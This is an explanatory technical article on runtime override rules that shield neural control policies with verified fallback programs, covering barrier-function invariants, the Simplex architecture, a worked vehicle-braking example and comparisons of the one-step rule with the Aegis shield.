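# Runtime override rules for shielding neural policies with verified programs

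## Background: a network, a verified program and an invariant

A runtime override rule is a test that a machine's control software runs, often many times a second, to decide which of two controllers acts next. One controller is a neural network that does the job well but that nobody has proved safe. The other is a simple program, usually worse at the job, that has been proved to keep the machine safe when it starts from any state in a known set. If the network's proposed action passes the test, it goes to the motors or the brakes; otherwise, the program's action replaces it. The program and the rule together form a *shield*, and each control step on which the program's action replaces the network's is an *override* (many papers write "intervention"). Papers also call the program by other names, including backup, baseline, safety and high-assurance controller.

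Shields belong to a wider class of mechanisms called run time assurance, in which the supervised controller need not be a network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn in May 2016. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. In this example, the pilot was the unverified controller, and the automatic roll and pull-up served as the program.

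### States, actions and steps

The definitions follow Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. The *state* s is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one instant. For a pendulum balancing upright, these are the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The *action* a is what the controller sends to the actuators. For the pendulum, it is a single number representing a push one way or the other. The *dynamics* are a function f that gives the rate at which the state changes, ṡ = f(s, a). If wind or a curving road affects the machine, the model includes a bounded disturbance added to f, and any proof must hold for every disturbance within the bounds.

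A digital controller reads the state, picks an action, holds that action constant for a fixed time T, and then reads the state again. Each period is a *control step*, or step for short. Zhu and colleagues approximate the state at the end of a step by Euler's method, s′ = s + f(s, a)·T, and use steps of 0.01 seconds in their simulations.

The network and the program are both functions from state to action, but the program is smaller. The program that Zhu and colleagues obtained for the pendulum just returns the value of −12.05η − 5.87ω.

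The *initial states* are those in which the machine may start. For the pendulum, these are the states with an angle within 20 degrees of upright and an angular velocity within 20 degrees per second. The *unsafe set* contains the states the machine must never enter, which for the pendulum are those where the angle reaches 90 degrees from upright or the angular velocity reaches 90 degrees per second. A controller is safe if no run that starts in an initial state ever enters the unsafe set.

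### Why the network is hard to verify

Simulation cannot prove that a network will never fail. On seven of the fifteen benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues tried, the network had no failures in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, but those runs cover only about fifty seconds of operation from each of a thousand starting points.

The obvious alternative is to track whole sets of states instead of single runs. A verifier starts from all the initial states at once, computes every state the machine could occupy one step later, and repeats. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exact computation is in general intractable with a network in the loop and nonlinear dynamics. Tools therefore compute a simpler set, often a box, that is certain to contain the true one. But the box also contains states that the machine could never reach,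 and the next step carries those forward too. The errors compound, and *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason such tools can't provide guarantees over unlimited time. After enough steps, the box overlaps the unsafe set even when the machine is in no danger, and the verifier can only return "inconclusive".

The network's structure means that each step takes a lot of computation to verify. Zhu and colleagues most often used hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons. If the neurons are the common kind that are either on or off, there are up to 2⁴⁴⁰ combinations, each with its own linear formula for the action. Most never occur, but a verifier has to rule them out or find bounds that cover them.

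The tools have improved considerably since 2019, when Zhu and colleagues found the leading ones ineffective for this purpose. But in *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability "the central obstacle". They ran six tools on twelve standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps, and their own tool solved ten. None of the six could certify a quadrotor with twelve state variables over 50 steps. At the step length Zhu and colleagues used, 50 steps would last half a second.

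Sirman and colleagues proved that a small network is safe for all time. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. They worked out by hand a condition on a single dose: the concentration already in the blood, plus the peak that the new dose will add, must not exceed the safe limit. A network verifier checks that condition, and a proof assistant extends it by induction to any number of doses. The way to prove safety over an unlimited horizon is therefore to find a set of states that the machine never leaves, rather than to follow it forward in time. Li and colleagues describe tools that check such sets for networks. But someone still has to find the set, and the network has to keep the machine inside it from every state in the set. Both tasks were much easier in the dosing problem than they would be for a quadrotor, because safety depended on one number,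 the concentration.

The search is far easier with a program of two coefficients. Substituting the program's formula into the dynamics eliminates the action, leaving an expression in the state alone. If the dynamics are polynomial, or are replaced with a polynomial approximation, that expression is a polynomial that standard solvers can handle. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the supervised controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller, for example by retraining the network.

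The main reason not to run the program by itself is that it is slow or clumsy. On a cart that balances a pole, Zhu and colleagues' program took about 1,900 steps on average to reach a steady state, while the shielded network took about 680.

### Invariants and barrier functions

An *invariant* for a program is a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the program is in control. For a safety proof, the invariant must also include every initial state. The proof is then by induction. The system starts inside the set and each step under the program keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however many steps it runs.

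To find an invariant, Zhu and colleagues look for a *barrier function* E, which assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

If E starts at or below zero, it stays there throughout the run, and E is positive at every unsafe state. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 therefore form an invariant that contains no unsafe states. The third condition is stricter than this argument needs, since it would be enough for E to stay at or below zero once there. But with the stricter condition, any weighted average of two functions that satisfy all three conditions also satisfies them, so an efficient convex solver can search for the coefficients of E. In most of the paper's experiments, E is a polynomial of degree at most four. If the solver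 finds no suitable polynomial, the program may still be safe, since perhaps no polynomial of that degree can prove it.

An invariant is usually much smaller than the set of states that are not unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but it can no longer brake in time. The states from which the program could still keep the machine safe make up the *recoverable set*. A computed invariant generally covers only part of this set, because a solver limited to certain polynomials cannot match its boundary exactly. The recoverable states outside the invariant are safe under the program, but the shield has no proof that they are.

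### Origin in the Simplex architecture

The arrangement is older than neural control and descends from Simplex, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They designed it so that engineers could replace the control software of a running plant even if the new version had faults, because a trusted safety controller backed it up. In a demonstration, they balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into its controller. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and cited the Boeing 777, whose elaborate main flight controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture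 for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual form of Simplex, in which a decision module switches to the simple controller when the plant might leave its safety region within the next update period. Zhu and colleagues kept this structure but distilled the simple controller, a program, from the neural network itself, so that it imitates the network as far as safety permits. They expected that the program would therefore seldom have to interrupt the network.

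### A vehicle and a wall

Polynomials of degree four are hard to picture, so the running example uses an invariant that takes only a few lines of school algebra. A vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. The action is an acceleration a, which is positive when the vehicle speeds up. The network may propose any acceleration. The program always brakes at b = 5 m/s² (a = −5) until the vehicle stops. The example assumes that braking never makes the vehicle reverse, as do the models in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016). The unsafe states are those with d < 0, so stopping just as the vehicle touches the wall counts as safe.

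Under braking the vehicle needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2b) metres. At 10 m/s that is 10 m. At 100 miles per hour, about 45 m/s, it is roughly 200 m, which disposes of the car two feet from the wall. The *margin* is the distance left over after a full stop:

m = d − v²/(2b)

Suppose the program brakes for a time t and the vehicle is still moving at the end. The new distance and speed are

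d′ = d − vt + bt²/2 and v′ = v − bt.

Squaring the new speed gives the new stopping distance:

v′²/(2b) = v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2

Braking for time t changes both the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by −vt + bt²/2. These changes cancel in the margin, so m′ = m. The margin also stays the same once the vehicle has stopped.

The set of states with m ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant. If m ≥ 0, then d is at least v²/(2b), which is never negative, so the set contains no unsafe state. The program keeps m constant, so the vehicle never leaves the set. The corresponding barrier function is E = −m, which satisfies the three conditions as long as every initial state has m ≥ 0. Unlike in most examples, the invariant here is the entire recoverable set, because the vehicle hits the wall if the program starts braking from any state with m < 0.

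The network's actions do change the margin. If it holds an acceleration a for a time T, and the vehicle does not come to a stop within that time, then

d′ = d − vT − aT²/2 and v′ = v + aT.

The stopping distance becomes v²/(2b) + (a/b)·(vT + aT²/2). Subtracting it from d′ and collecting terms gives

m′ = m − (1 + a/b)·T·(v + aT/2).

The factor T·(v + aT/2) is the distance covered during the step. A vehicle that holds its speed (a = 0) loses one metre of margin for every metre it travels. One that accelerates at 5 m/s² loses two, because it gets closer to the wall and its stopping distance also grows. One that brakes at half strength loses half a metre. Under the program, a = −b, so the factor 1 + a/b is zero and the margin does not change.

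For example, a vehicle 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s has a margin of 1 m. If the network holds that speed for one step of 0.1 seconds, the margin drops to exactly zero and the program can still stop in time. If the network instead accelerates at 2 m/s², the margin falls to about −0.41 m. The vehicle is then 9.99 m from the wall and needs 10.40 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 2 m/s even if the program brakes from that moment on.

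### What an override rule has to settle

An override rule must catch that acceleration before the vehicle carries it out, while the wall is still 11 m away and no sensor shows a problem. The natural choice is to predict the state that the network's action would lead to, although some rules predict nothing and only measure how far that action differs from the program's. If the rule uses a prediction, its designer must choose how far ahead to predict and what test the prediction must pass. The one-step rule predicts one step ahead, while other rules simulate a longer period in which the program eventually takes over. The test may be whether the predicted state lies in an invariant computed in advance, or only whether the simulated path avoids unsafe states.

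After an override, some condition must determine when the network regains control. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives this "reverse switching" its own test, separate from the one that brings the program in. The choice of condition matters because braking never increases the vehicle's margin m, so a rule that returns control only after m grows would never return it.

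## The one-step rule: test the predicted next state against the invariant

The simplest rule that uses a prediction looks ahead by a single control step. Zhu and colleagues write it as three lines, their Algorithm 3, which the shield runs at every step. It needs the current state s, the model f, the network, the program and the program's barrier function E:

```
1  predict s′ = s + f(s, network(s))·T
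2  if E(s′) ≤ 0, return network(s)
3  otherwise, return program(s)
```

Line 1 gets an action from the network and, before anything is sent to the actuators, uses the model to predict the state s′ that the action would lead to at the end of the step. Line 2 evaluates the barrier function at s′, which for the pendulum is a polynomial with two inputs. If the result is zero or negative, s′ lies in the invariant, and the network's action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, line 3 discards the action and returns the program's action for the current state s.

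The network's action may be harmless even when the value in line 2 is positive, since s′ can be a recoverable state outside the invariant. How often the rule discards a harmless action therefore depends on how much of the recoverable set the invariant covers.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) calls the same rule a Simplex filter and defines it for any pair of primary and backup controllers. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls an action recoverable if it keeps the machine inside the recoverable set through the next step, and requires the rule to override every action that is not recoverable. A rule that also overrides some recoverable actions is still safe, but those extra overrides are unnecessary.

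### The safety proof and its premises

The shield is safe if the machine starts every step in the invariant, because the invariant contains no unsafe state. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that it does. Suppose the machine is in the invariant now. If the network's action passes the test, the machine moves to the predicted state, which is in the invariant. If the action fails, the program acts instead, and it keeps the machine in the invariant from any state inside it. In both cases, the next step also starts in the invariant.

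The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it still holds after retraining. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) use this in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* to keep a machine safe while its network is still learning. They periodically distil a better program from the improved network and verify only that program.

The proof depends on four other premises, one of which is that the machine starts inside the invariant. If it starts outside, the program may still keep it safe, but the proof does not guarantee that.

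The proof also relies on the model being correct in two places. The machine must reach the state that line 1 predicted when the network acts, and it must follow the equations that the verifier checked when the program acts. The prediction and the verification may use different equations. Clement and colleagues predict the result of the supervised controller's action with the known dynamics but verify the program on a neural approximation of them, so their theorem has to assume that the approximation is exact throughout the invariant.

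The most easily overlooked premise is that the program has been verified on the whole invariant. If the program always ran alone, it would be enough to check the states it reaches from the initial states. But the network may drive the machine into a part of the invariant that the program would never have visited, and the program must take over there. Successful test runs of the program from ordinary starting points are no evidence about that part. The barrier conditions of Zhu and colleagues cover it because they require that E never increases on any step the program could take, from any state.

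The check must also finish before the machine needs its next action. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that a prediction that overruns its control period compromises the safety check, and mention designs that fall back on a stored safe command when time runs out. With the one-step rule, the shield can compute the program's action first and send it whenever the test is late. The induction still holds because the program's action is safe in every state in the invariant.

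### Why the test is on the next state

The rule tests the predicted next state because the program's guarantee applies only inside the invariant. A test of the current state would allow every action while the machine is inside, including one that takes it outside. The program would then take over in a state from which nobody has proved that it can recover.

Testing only the current state also ignores the proposed action. Suppose the vehicle approaching a wall at 10 m/s has a margin (the distance left over after a full stop) of 1.2 m. Holding that speed for a 0.1-second step is safe, but accelerating at 2 m/s² is not. Because the state is the same in both cases, a rule that tests only the state must allow both actions or block both.

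It is equally important to test the next state against the invariant, not just the unsafe set. Suppose the vehicle is 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the network keeps outputting an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the rule overrides the network only if the predicted position is behind the wall. The rule lets the vehicle accelerate for a second. It first overrides the network when the vehicle is half a metre from the wall and moving at 12 m/s, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 11.8 m/s.

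### The vehicle under the one-step rule

The one-step rule handles the same approach differently. With T = 0.1 s, v = 10 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the formula for the loss of margin, (1 + a/b)·T·(v + aT/2), gives

1.4 × 0.1 × 10.1 = 1.414 m.

The rule therefore accepts the proposal only if the margin is at least 1.414 m. Euler's method, which omits the term aT²/2 from the distance, would put the threshold a centimetre too low. At 11.5 m from the wall, the margin is 1.5 m, so the proposal passes. The table shows what happens if the network keeps proposing 2 m/s².

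| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Margin needed (m) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 11.50 | 1.500 | 1.414 | network accelerates |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.49 | 0.086 | 1.442 | program brakes |
| 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.50 | 0.086 | 1.372 | program brakes |
| … | … | … | … | … | program brakes |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.112 | program brakes |
| 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.086 | 0.042 | network accelerates |

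The single accepted step uses up nearly all the margin. The program then brakes at full strength for 20 steps, until the vehicle is moving at 0.2 m/s and is 9 cm from the wall. The margin stays at 0.086 m during this time because braking at 5 m/s² leaves it unchanged. As the vehicle slows, it covers less ground in each step, so the same acceleration would use up less margin, and eventually the proposal passes again.

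At time 0.1 s, the rule would also reject a more sensible network's proposal to hold the speed steady or brake at half strength. It accepts only braking at about 4.57 m/s² or harder, which is nearly what the program does anyway. If the rule had tested the current state instead, it would have allowed the second acceleration, because the margin of 0.086 m is still positive. The vehicle would then have hit the wall at about 3.7 m/s, even with full braking from the next step on.

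So the rule is safe, but it intervenes only at the last possible step, when nothing short of nearly full braking will work. Some designers want this. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft systems with several escape manoeuvres that deliberately use the last one available, so as not to bother the pilot. They are less enthusiastic about doing this in a car, since passengers notice when a system can only intervene by braking as hard as possible. The example also shows that the number of overrides is a poor measure of how often the network got into trouble, since a single approach to one wall produced 20 overrides. Zhu and colleagues saw similar runs of consecutive overrides in a simulated platoon of eight cars.

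### Programs with several branches

A single formula is not always enough. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches, with position x and velocity y. The first program they found, 0.39x − 1.41y, came with an invariant that did not contain all the initial states. At the initial state x = 2.249, y = 2, for instance, its barrier polynomial is about 1,129, far above zero. So they searched for another program to deal with that state and found 0.88x − 2.34y, whose own barrier polynomial is about −164 there. Together, the two invariants cover every initial state, and the combined program is:

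```
if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.88x − 2.34y
else abort
```

For this program, the override rule uses the union of the two invariants, so a predicted state passes if either polynomial is zero or negative there. The union is itself an invariant of the combined program because the program's conditions ensure that each formula acts only inside its own invariant. Without those conditions, the union might not be an invariant. If the current state is in the first invariant, the first formula acts and the next state is also in the first invariant. If the current state is only in the second invariant, the second formula acts and the next state is in the second. In both cases the next state is in the union, even if the machine switches from one branch to the other between steps.

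The machine reaches the last branch, "abort", only if its current state s is outside both invariants. A rejected proposal from the network never leads there, because the override rule tests the predicted state s′ but runs the program on s, which the induction places in one of the invariants. The theorem rules out the abort branch as long as its premises hold, so reaching it means that a premise has failed. Perhaps the machine started outside the invariants, or a gust exceeded the bounds in the model. No action is proven safe at that point, but a moving vehicle still has to do something, so an engineer must choose a best-effort action in advance. For the vehicle at the wall, the obvious choice is to brake anyway, which reduces the speed of the impact.

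Jäger and colleagues similarly use a union of safe regions in their shield for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The shield has several programs, all versions of one path-following controller with different speeds and lookahead distances. It accepts the network's action if the predicted state lies in any program's safe region. It also records which program's region contained that state, and switches to that program if the network's next action fails the test.

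They also use intersections to handle bends of different sharpness. A program that can recover on a gentle bend may fail on a sharp one, so they compute a separate region for each range of path curvature. If the path ahead runs through several ranges, the predicted state must lie in the regions for all of them. One suitable program is enough because the designer can choose which program to use, but the state must be safe for every bend that might come up because the designer can't choose the bend.

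### Three ways to compute the test

A short formula gives the vehicle's next state, but most machines have no such formula. For these, Phan and colleagues list three ways to decide whether an action could take the machine out of the recoverable set within one step. They differ in how much computation they need at runtime and how many good actions they reject.

The method that takes the least computation is to shrink the invariant set in advance. The designer works out the furthest the state could move in one step under any action, removes a border of that width from the set, and overrides the network whenever the current state is outside what is left. Testing the current state is safe here because the border leaves room for the worst possible step. Mehmood and colleagues use this method for groups of robots, where a robot cannot predict a single next state because it does not know what its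 neighbours will do. Each robot computes the fastest rate at which its barrier value could fall, multiplies that by the length of a step, and switches to the program if the current value is below the product.

The shield makes one comparison per condition and can do so before the network proposes an action, but it restricts the network more. If the vehicle can accelerate at up to 5 m/s², the worst step at 10 m/s uses up 2.05 m of margin. With a margin of 1.5 m, the program would take over at once, even from a network that was already braking. The border also has to be wide enough for the whole step. Using the worst rate of margin loss at the start of the step gives a border of 2.00 m, which is 5 cm too little because the vehicle speeds up during the step. A careful designer therefore uses the worst rate at any moment of the step.

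Simulating one step, as Algorithm 3 does, is more permissive because it considers only the action the network has proposed. It requires one evaluation of the model and one of the barrier function. On the fifteen benchmarks of Zhu and colleagues, the shield added between 2% and 21% to the running time of the network alone. The increase was largest on an 18-variable oscillator, where the program had to act unusually often. On the delivery robot, which has a desktop-class processor, the decision module of Jäger and colleagues took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case is the one that matters, because a single late check breaks the timing premise, but it still took less than a tenth of the control period.

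When the same action can lead to different results, because of wind, a slippery road or another vehicle, the shield has to compute the set of all states the machine could reach in one step, rather than simulate a single one, and check that the whole set lies in the invariant. Under the rule that Anderson and colleagues define, the network acts only if every possible next state is in the invariant.

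Suppose the vehicle's actual acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Guaranteed braking drops to 4.5 m/s², so the stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 11.11 m. A command of 2 m/s² may produce 2.5 m/s², which reduces the margin by about 1.58 m. The vehicle must be 12.69 m from the wall before the rule accepts the command, compared with 11.41 m when the model was exact.

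In this example, the worst case is easy to find because more acceleration is always worse. In general, the shield has to enclose a curved set in a simpler shape, as verifiers for whole networks do, though the excess has little time to build up over one step. The main difficulty is processor time. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) adapted an algorithm that computes reachable sets during operation to always finish by a deadline. The shortest deadline they could guarantee on a small Infineon microprocessor was about 33 ms. That would fit within the vehicle's 100 ms steps, but not the 10 ms steps of Zhu and colleagues. Jäger and colleagues describe a compromise in which the shield first simulates one step and checks the predicted state against a stored region, then computes reachable sets only if the state falls outside it.

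### The restricted pendulum

Zhu and colleagues first ran their rule on the pendulum with the original limits of 90 degrees and 90 degrees per second, and the program never had to act. They then tightened both limits to 30, as one might for a vehicle like a Segway that must not swing far. They kept the network trained under the looser limits and found a new program with a smaller invariant. This is a fair test of the rule because the network learned behavior that the new limits forbid.

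In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe set 41 times without the shield and never with it. The program replaced the network's action on 414 of the 5 million steps (0.00828%), or about once every two minutes at 0.01 seconds per step.

The absence of violations is consistent with the proof. The simulated pendulum follows the same equations that the shield uses for its predictions, so the proof's assumption about the model holds by construction, and a violation would have meant a mistake in the proof or the code. The experiment is more useful for measuring how much the shield interfered with the network, which was very little here. There were about ten overrides for each violation by the unshielded network. We can't tell from the totals how many of these overrides were needed, since correcting one dangerous swing may take several.

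In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's angle to 23 degrees, although it could start at 20. One formula was no longer enough, and the search produced a program with three branches. The network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. The shielded network never failed, and the program intervened only 65 times.

### A learned certificate

The rule works with any invariant, whatever its source, as long as someone has verified it. Clement and colleagues replaced the polynomial with a small neural network. Their starting point is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that gives every state a value V: the worst violation of the safety limits that will ever occur from there under the best possible control. The states with V ≤ 0 are those from which the machine can stay safe. Computing V exactly means solving an equation over the whole state space, which becomes infeasible beyond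 a few variables. So they train a network to approximate V and then verify two conditions:

- If V(s) ≤ 0, then s is not unsafe.
- If V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the next state under the program.

Unlike the barrier function E, V may rise as long as it stays at or below zero. Clement and colleagues give up the convex solver in exchange for this looser condition. They search for regions of states that break either condition, retrain the network on examples from those regions, and repeat. When the search finds no more examples, an exact solver either proves both conditions for the whole state space or returns a counterexample for further training. This is feasible partly because the network for V has only 64 hidden neurons, compared with 440 in a typical policy of Zhu and colleagues, and partly because the conditions cover only one step ahead.

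They compared this with an earlier training method that looks for one violating state at a time. To measure coverage, they sampled 100,000 states for each task, kept those from which the program ran for 100 steps without a violation, and counted how many of these the certificate included. The results are averages over three training runs, with a time limit of 150 minutes.

| Task | State variables | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, new method | Minutes, earlier method | Minutes, new method |
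|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 | 2 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 | 21 |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 | 29 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 | 33 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 | 29 |

The new method is faster on every task and is the only one that produced a certificate for the racing car. But on the cart and pole, the certificate still excludes more than half of the states from which the program was safe in simulation, and the rule would treat all of them as off limits.

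The racing car experiment uses the certificate to shield a one-tenth-scale vehicle. The override rule is the same as in Algorithm 3, with V in place of E. The supervised controller is a conventional path follower that steers towards a point ahead on a planned route, so the learned part of this shield is the invariant. The program steers towards the middle of the free corridor. In a physics simulation with randomly placed obstacles, disturbed sensor readings and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the path follower alone collided in all five runs and the program alone collided in four. The shielded car had no collisions, and the shield intervened on 58% of steps on average.

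The verified program crashed in four of five runs. Its proof assumes that the corridor's width never changes and that steering takes effect at once, and neither is true in the simulation. Clement and colleagues therefore added two steps that are not in their theorem. The shield first predicts where the car will be once the delayed steering command takes effect, and runs the test from there. It also brakes if that state is outside the certified set or the car exceeds its operating limits. The full system had no collisions, but in only five runs, and the proof alone cannot account for that result. Using the same certificate on a real track it had not driven before, the car passed six obstacles and returned towards its planned path.

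## Comparing the network's action with the program's action

At runtime, the one-step rule needs a model to predict the next state and an invariant to test that state against. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a tool that builds shields that use neither. The shield's program computes its own action K from the current state, and the rule compares K with the network's proposed action c. If |c − K| is greater than a fixed threshold λ, the shield sends K to the actuators. Otherwise, it sends c.

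The saving is easiest to see in a shield for a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω. With the method of Zhu and colleagues, the shield has to evaluate a polynomial p of degree four:

```
p(η, ω) = 8.35η⁴ − 0.01η³ω + 0.05η²ω² − 0.09ηω³ + 1.25ω⁴
          + 2.24η³ + 0.07η²ω − 0.02ηω² + 0.22ω³
          + 5.05η² − 3.08ηω + 4.65ω² − 1.89η + 6.75ω − 16.13

1  predict the next state (η′, ω′) under the network's action c
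2  if p(η′, ω′) > 0, return −0.12η − 0.97ω
3  otherwise, return c
```

The Aegis shield for the same quadcopter is much shorter:

```
1  K = −0.48η − 1.29ω
2  if |c − K| > 0.59, return K
3  otherwise, return c
```

The gap widens as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree four has up to 15 coefficients in two variables and up to 330 in seven, while a linear program that computes four actions from seven variables has 28 coefficients.

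One shield can also accept a proposed action that the other rejects. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, K is about −0.50, so the Aegis shield accepts only actions between −1.09 and 0.09. The polynomial is about −13.8 there, far enough below zero that the one-step shield would accept any action that moves the state only slightly in one step. Aegis is stricter in this state. If it overrides less often in practice, that is because the network's actions are usually similar to the program's.

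### How Aegis finds the program and the threshold

Aegis first estimates a linear model of the machine. It changes each state variable and the action by a tiny amount around a starting point and records how the machine's rate of change responds. A standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, then uses this model to produce an initial program whose coefficients minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions.

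Aegis then computes the set of states from which that program would never break the safety limits, according to the linear model. If the set leaves out some initial states, Aegis adjusts the coefficients to earn more reward from those states and recomputes the set. For a pendulum with limits of 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second, the first program failed at the corner of the initial set where the angle is 20 degrees and the velocity is 20 degrees per second. Changing the coefficients from −1.902 and 1.000 to −1.913 and 0.989 included that corner.

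Once the program is fixed, Aegis searches for the λ that minimizes

log(V + 1) − V*/(I + 1).

V is the number of safety violations in a batch of simulated runs, I is the number of overrides, and V* is the number of overrides that prevented a violation. The first term penalizes a threshold loose enough to allow dangerous actions, and the second rewards one whose overrides mostly prevent violations.

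No formula gives V, V* or I for a particular λ, so Aegis has to simulate the shielded machine to score each candidate. Bayesian optimization limits the number of simulations. It fits a statistical curve to the scores so far, uses the curve to pick the λ with the largest expected improvement, simulates the machine with that λ, and refits the curve. For the pendulum, the search chose a λ of about 0.22.

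The objective can favor a threshold with one safety violation over a threshold with none. A single violation adds only log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, while the second term is always less than 1. For example, a threshold with one violation and 90% necessary overrides would score better than one with no violations and 10% necessary overrides. Two violations add 1.10, which no improvement in the second term can offset.

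### Results on eight simulated systems

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the one-step shields of Zhu and colleagues on eight systems, using 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each system. The networks alone violated the safety limits in an average of 79 of the 1,000 runs, and in 182 for the quadcopter. No run with either shield violated them. The table shows the total number of overrides and the running time that each shield added.

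| System | Overrides, one-step | Overrides, Aegis | Added time, one-step (s) | Added time, Aegis (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 296 | 232 | 1.38 | 0.60 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 50 | 45 | 2.07 | 0.71 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 211 | 120 | 2.45 | 1.12 |
| Cart and pole, smaller network | 1,941 | 1,133 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Cart and pole, larger network | 826 | 690 | 1.93 | 1.48 |
| Self-driving car, 2 m limit | 147 | 127 | 2.45 | 1.82 |
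| Self-driving car, 1.5 m limit | 292 | 139 | 3.48 | 1.04 |
| Platoon of four cars | 18 | 17 | 5.47 | 2.16 |
| Average | 473 | 313 | 2.76 | 1.28 |

(A summary sentence in the paper gives Aegis an average of 384 overrides, but the eight figures average 313.)

Aegis was faster on every system. It used about a quarter of the memory, and building a shield took 112 seconds on average instead of 337. The reduction in overrides varied more across systems. Almost two thirds of it came from one of the two cart-and-pole systems, and on the platoon the difference was one override.

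Overrides were rare, but they seem to have delayed settling considerably. The networks alone took 13.3 steps on average to reach a steady state, the programs alone took 25.1, and the networks with Aegis shields took 23.6. At most 2,370 of the 8,000 runs could have included an override. If the settling times come from comparable runs, the runs with overrides must have taken at least about 35 extra steps on average.

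Shi and colleagues also removed parts of Aegis to see which ones mattered. When they kept the first program instead of refining it, they found an average of 43 violations per 1,000 runs. When they kept the refined program but picked λ at random, the average rose to 117, more than the 79 with no shield, and the number of overrides doubled to 642.

They blame thresholds that were too strict or too loose, but neither seems enough to explain why the shield did worse than no shield. A very strict threshold leaves the program in charge nearly all the time, which should be safe. A very loose one leaves the network in charge, which should produce about 79 violations. The extra violations presumably come from mixing the two controllers. The network can move the machine to a state from which the program cannot recover, and the rule may switch to the program only then.

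### How much the zero violations prove

Aegis proves that its program, acting alone on the linear model, keeps the machine safe when started from any initial state. But under the shield, the network may act whenever its proposal is within λ of K, and over many steps those small differences can take the machine out of the set that Aegis computed. The rule would not detect this, because it never checks the machine's state.

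The only evidence that λ is small enough comes from simulated runs. If a system has no violations in 1,000 independent runs, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three runs in a thousand. This is much weaker than a proof, and it covers only runs that start and unfold like those in the test. Both shields had no violations, but only the one-step rule also has an inductive proof of safety.

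The linear model is another weak point. Shi and colleagues compared its predictions with the original simulator over 5,000 steps and found an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But the networks settle in about 13 steps, so nearly all of that comparison probably took place close to the resting position, where a linear model is most accurate. At 30 degrees, for example, a linear model of a pendulum overstates the pull of gravity by nearly 5% because it replaces sin η with η. A proof would need a bound on the error over the whole region, which a small average error doesn't provide.

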